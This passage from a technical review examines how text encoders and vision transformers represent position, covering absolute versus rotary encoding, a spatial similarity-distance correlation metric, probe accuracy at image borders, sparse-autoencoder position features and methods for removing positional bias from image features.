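The claim that separate streams improve linguistic representations should be treated with some caution. The split model scored best on 42 of the 65 linguistic phenomena in a benchmark, but the detailed tables list identical scores for the absolute and offset-bias encoders on all 65. This is hardly possible for two different models, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The split model also has about 6% more parameters than these two. A rotary encoder of matching width is a better comparison, and the split model beat it in four of five fields.

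All of these results come from small models with short inputs. It is unknown whether a separate stream would also settle into two slow waves in a model with billions of parameters, or in a decoder.

### Measuring position on a grid

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows and 14 columns. Most models add a class token, which has no place in the image and collects information for the final classification. A patch's position has two coordinates, its row and its column. Models with absolute position embeddings add a learned vector for each patch position. Rotary models rotate half of each head's pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the row, and the other half by an angle that depends on the column.

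Neighbouring patches often look alike, which makes position harder to isolate than in text. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) proposed the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC). This is the rank correlation, across all pairs of patches, between the cosine similarity of their hidden states and their closeness on the grid. An untrained model with no position signal scored about 0.6 because of the images alone.

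Mannes therefore shuffled the patches before the first layer while leaving the position signal attached to each place in the sequence. In trained models without a position signal, SSDC then fell to nearly zero at every layer, while models with absolute or rotary encoding kept a substantial part of their SSDC. Shuffling breaks the link between position and content in images, as random tokens do in text. It would also improve averaging, because photographs tend to have sky at the top and the main object in the middle, so the plain average at a fixed patch includes typical content as well as position.

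### Rotary vision models build position from the border

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi et al., 2026) applied these tools to four absolute and four rotary models with 12 blocks each. In the absolute models, SSDC is high from the input onwards. In the rotary models, it starts near zero and reaches 68% to 100% of its peak by block 4. With every rotation switched off, SSDC stays below 0.02 and probes for row and column fall to chance accuracy.

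So rotary encoding without a mask leaves absolute position in the hidden states. The table gives SSDC and the accuracy of a probe that predicts the exact patch out of 196. In the last column, the patches cannot attend to the class token or to registers, which are extra tokens that some models add.

| Rotary model | SSDC, block 4 | SSDC, block 11 | Exact patch, block 4 | Same, extra tokens blocked |
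|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver ViT-B | 0.47 | 0.40 | 28.4% | 11.5% |
| Naver ViT-S | 0.37 | 0.36 | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 31.6% | 13.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 31.9% | 5.5% |

The position information comes largely from the edge of the image. At block 4, the probes predict a patch's row or column with 95% to 100% accuracy at the border, but only 14% to 56% in the centre. With the extra tokens blocked, accuracy at the border is still 72% to 91%.

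Mannes and colleagues conclude that the border anchors absolute position. The extra tokens also seem to matter a good deal, since blocking them cuts exact-patch accuracy by more than half in every model (last column). The two explanations are compatible. A patch near a border has fewer close neighbours to attend to, so its attention to the class token can change, and the amount of the class token's value it receives then reflects its position.

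### Switching off the rotations in the early blocks

To test whether later blocks can supply position by themselves, the researchers switched off all rotations in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6. By block 11, SSDC had returned to between 50% and 71% of its normal level above the floor. When they switched off only the row rotations or only the column rotations in those blocks, the probe for the missing coordinate regained 21% to 47%.

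The paper calls this rebuilding, but later blocks may be adding what they always add rather than making a repair, since every block of a rotary model applies the rotations in normal use too. Which blocks contribute more also varies by model. In Naver ViT-B, rotations in the last six blocks alone give 71% of the normal SSDC, against 48% for the first six alone. In DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta, the last six give 50% and the first six give 85%.

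Some groups of heads contribute mostly to one coordinate. In Naver ViT-B, each group consists of the six heads with the same number in blocks 6 to 11, which share no weights. Leaving one group's rotations off lowered the recovery of the row by 5.2 percentage points and that of the column by only 0.1. Removing this group lowered classification accuracy by 4.3 points when the early rotations were off, but by only 0.5 points in the intact model.

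Performance stays below normal even though SSDC returns. With the early rotations off, Naver ViT-B classified 70.5% of images correctly, compared with 84.6% normally and 38.8% with all rotations off.

Another model, which has both absolute position vectors and rotations, shows more clearly how position that a probe can read differs from position that the model can use. Removing the rotations slightly raises a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch at block 4, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowers classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. The rotations evidently do something that absolute position in the hidden states can't replace, presumably letting the model compare patches by their offset.

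### Bands of rows and columns in absolute models

Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states entering block 2 of the absolute models. About 20 of its 3,840 features respond to position. In the main model, nearly every one of these is active in a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands cover the grid in order. Setting these features to zero lowered SSDC to 0.23 or less, and it never recovered in later blocks, where the position vectors, unlike the rotations, are not applied again.

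A sparse autoencoder splits a smooth curve into overlapping stretches, and the number of stretches depends on its settings as well as on the curve, so having 20 features does not mean having 20 dimensions. The features also do not capture all of the position information. When the researchers zeroed them but added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, a probe still identified the exact patch 57% to 93% of the time.

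The two measures diverge when the position vectors are shuffled among the patches. Each place in the sequence still gets its own fixed vector, so probe accuracy stays at about 100%. But neighbouring places no longer get similar vectors, so SSDC drops to about 0.01. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence that position is present, but not that it is arranged along a smooth curve or sheet.

Swapping these features provides the best evidence that the models use them. Swapping a patch's positional features with those of the patch at the same position in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, while swapping them between patches of the same image lowered it by another 24 to 31 points. Both swaps insert features that the model produced itself, so unfamiliar values are less likely to explain the drop than they would be if the features were deleted.

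### The mean decomposition applied to images

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Song and Zhong's averaging to study attention. It splits hidden states from 5,000 images and treats everything non-positional as content. The hidden states come from a supervised vision transformer and from DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images and preceded DINOv3. Both models use absolute position vectors.

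The paper then applies a singular value decomposition to each head's query-key matrix W, which turns the score into a sum of separate channels, or modes:

score = Σ_i σ_i (h_t · u_i)(h_s · v_i)

Mode i is active when the query's hidden state points along u_i and the key's points along v_i, and σ_i is its strength. Projecting the positional and content parts onto u_i and v_i shows which kind of information each mode compares. A content–content mode might link an eye to a head, while a position–position mode might link the left side of an image to the right, regardless of what the image shows. A content–position mode combines an object part with a location.

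Content–content terms are the largest in both models, followed by content–position terms, which are larger in DINOv2. One kind of information dominates most single modes. These results add some detail to the findings on GPT-2, where Song and Zhong judged whole heads by eye, and suggest that the cross terms are not negligible in images. However, the paper measures the size of each term, not its variation across keys.

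As a check on the split, the paper reports that linear classifiers trained to predict a token's patch from the content part did no better than chance. This result was guaranteed, because subtracting the positional means makes the average vector equal at every patch, and a linear classifier trained on classes with equal averages does best by ignoring the input. The same would happen in any model, including one that encodes position in the lengths of its vectors.

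In DINOv2, the positional means form a nearly flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised model, the sheet shrinks almost to a line by layer 5. Means that vary smoothly across the image would form roughly the sheet seen in DINOv2, because the slowest waves on a grid are one along the rows and one along the columns. The line is less expected, because it means that the positional means vary mostly along one direction.

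Even so, the other coordinate may not be lost. In a similar supervised model, Mannes and colleagues could still identify the exact patch 71% of the time at block 5, but only 8% of the time by block 11. At that depth, accuracy was 35% and 91% in two other supervised models trained to classify the same kinds of images, so how much position information fades depends on more than the task.

### Removing position from image features

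Researchers working on image features had already encountered the positional part as a problem, because it made patches match others at the same place instead of others with the same content. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divided the features into a content term, a term that depends only on position, and an interaction term. It fitted these terms to many random crops of one image instead of averaging over images. The terms can be separated this way because the content moves with the crop while the positional pattern stays fixed. In DINOv2, a measure of dependence on position fell from 0.44 in the raw features to 0.22 in the content term.

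Yang and colleagues attributed the patterns to the position vectors at the input, and the patterns did not appear in a version of DINOv2 trained without those vectors. But positional bias can also arise without them. *INSID3* (2026) reports a much stronger bias in DINOv3, which uses rotary encoding instead, than in DINOv2, although the two models also differ in their training. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports positional biases across several training methods and encodings, often as simple ramps across the image.

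Later methods remove the bias by projection. *Franca* (2025) repeatedly subtracts the directions that best predict row and column. *INSID3*, whose procedure *DINO-KNN* (2026) describes in full, feeds the model an image of random noise, takes the leading singular directions of the resulting features, and deletes them from the features of every other image. In DINOv3, this suppressed matches at the same location and left matches between similar objects intact, so position and content must overlap little in those directions. However, *ElasticDino* (2026) warns that removing all positional information severely weakens a model's ability to represent how objects are arranged.

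### Do text and image encoders agree?

With absolute position vectors, position is easy to read in the early layers of both text encoders and vision transformers, and usually harder to read near the output. The two kinds of model seem to differ with rotary encoding. The rotary text encoder's R² never exceeds 0.32 and ends at 0.06, whereas all four rotary image models still show clear positional structure in their last block.

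Distance may explain part of this. No patch in a 14 by 14 grid is more than six steps from a border along either axis, but a token in a 512-token text can be 255 steps from the nearest end. In the image models, accuracy already falls steeply over those six steps. If the signal in text fades over even a few dozen tokens, it doesn't extend to most of a long text and would have little effect on a single linear fit over all positions.

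The measures also differ, because only the image studies shuffled the content. Running the rotary text encoder on random tokens and plotting the probe's accuracy against the distance to the nearest end would make the results comparable. High accuracy near the ends would mean that text and image encoders work alike. Low accuracy there would suggest that they differ because of the training task or the text model's small size.
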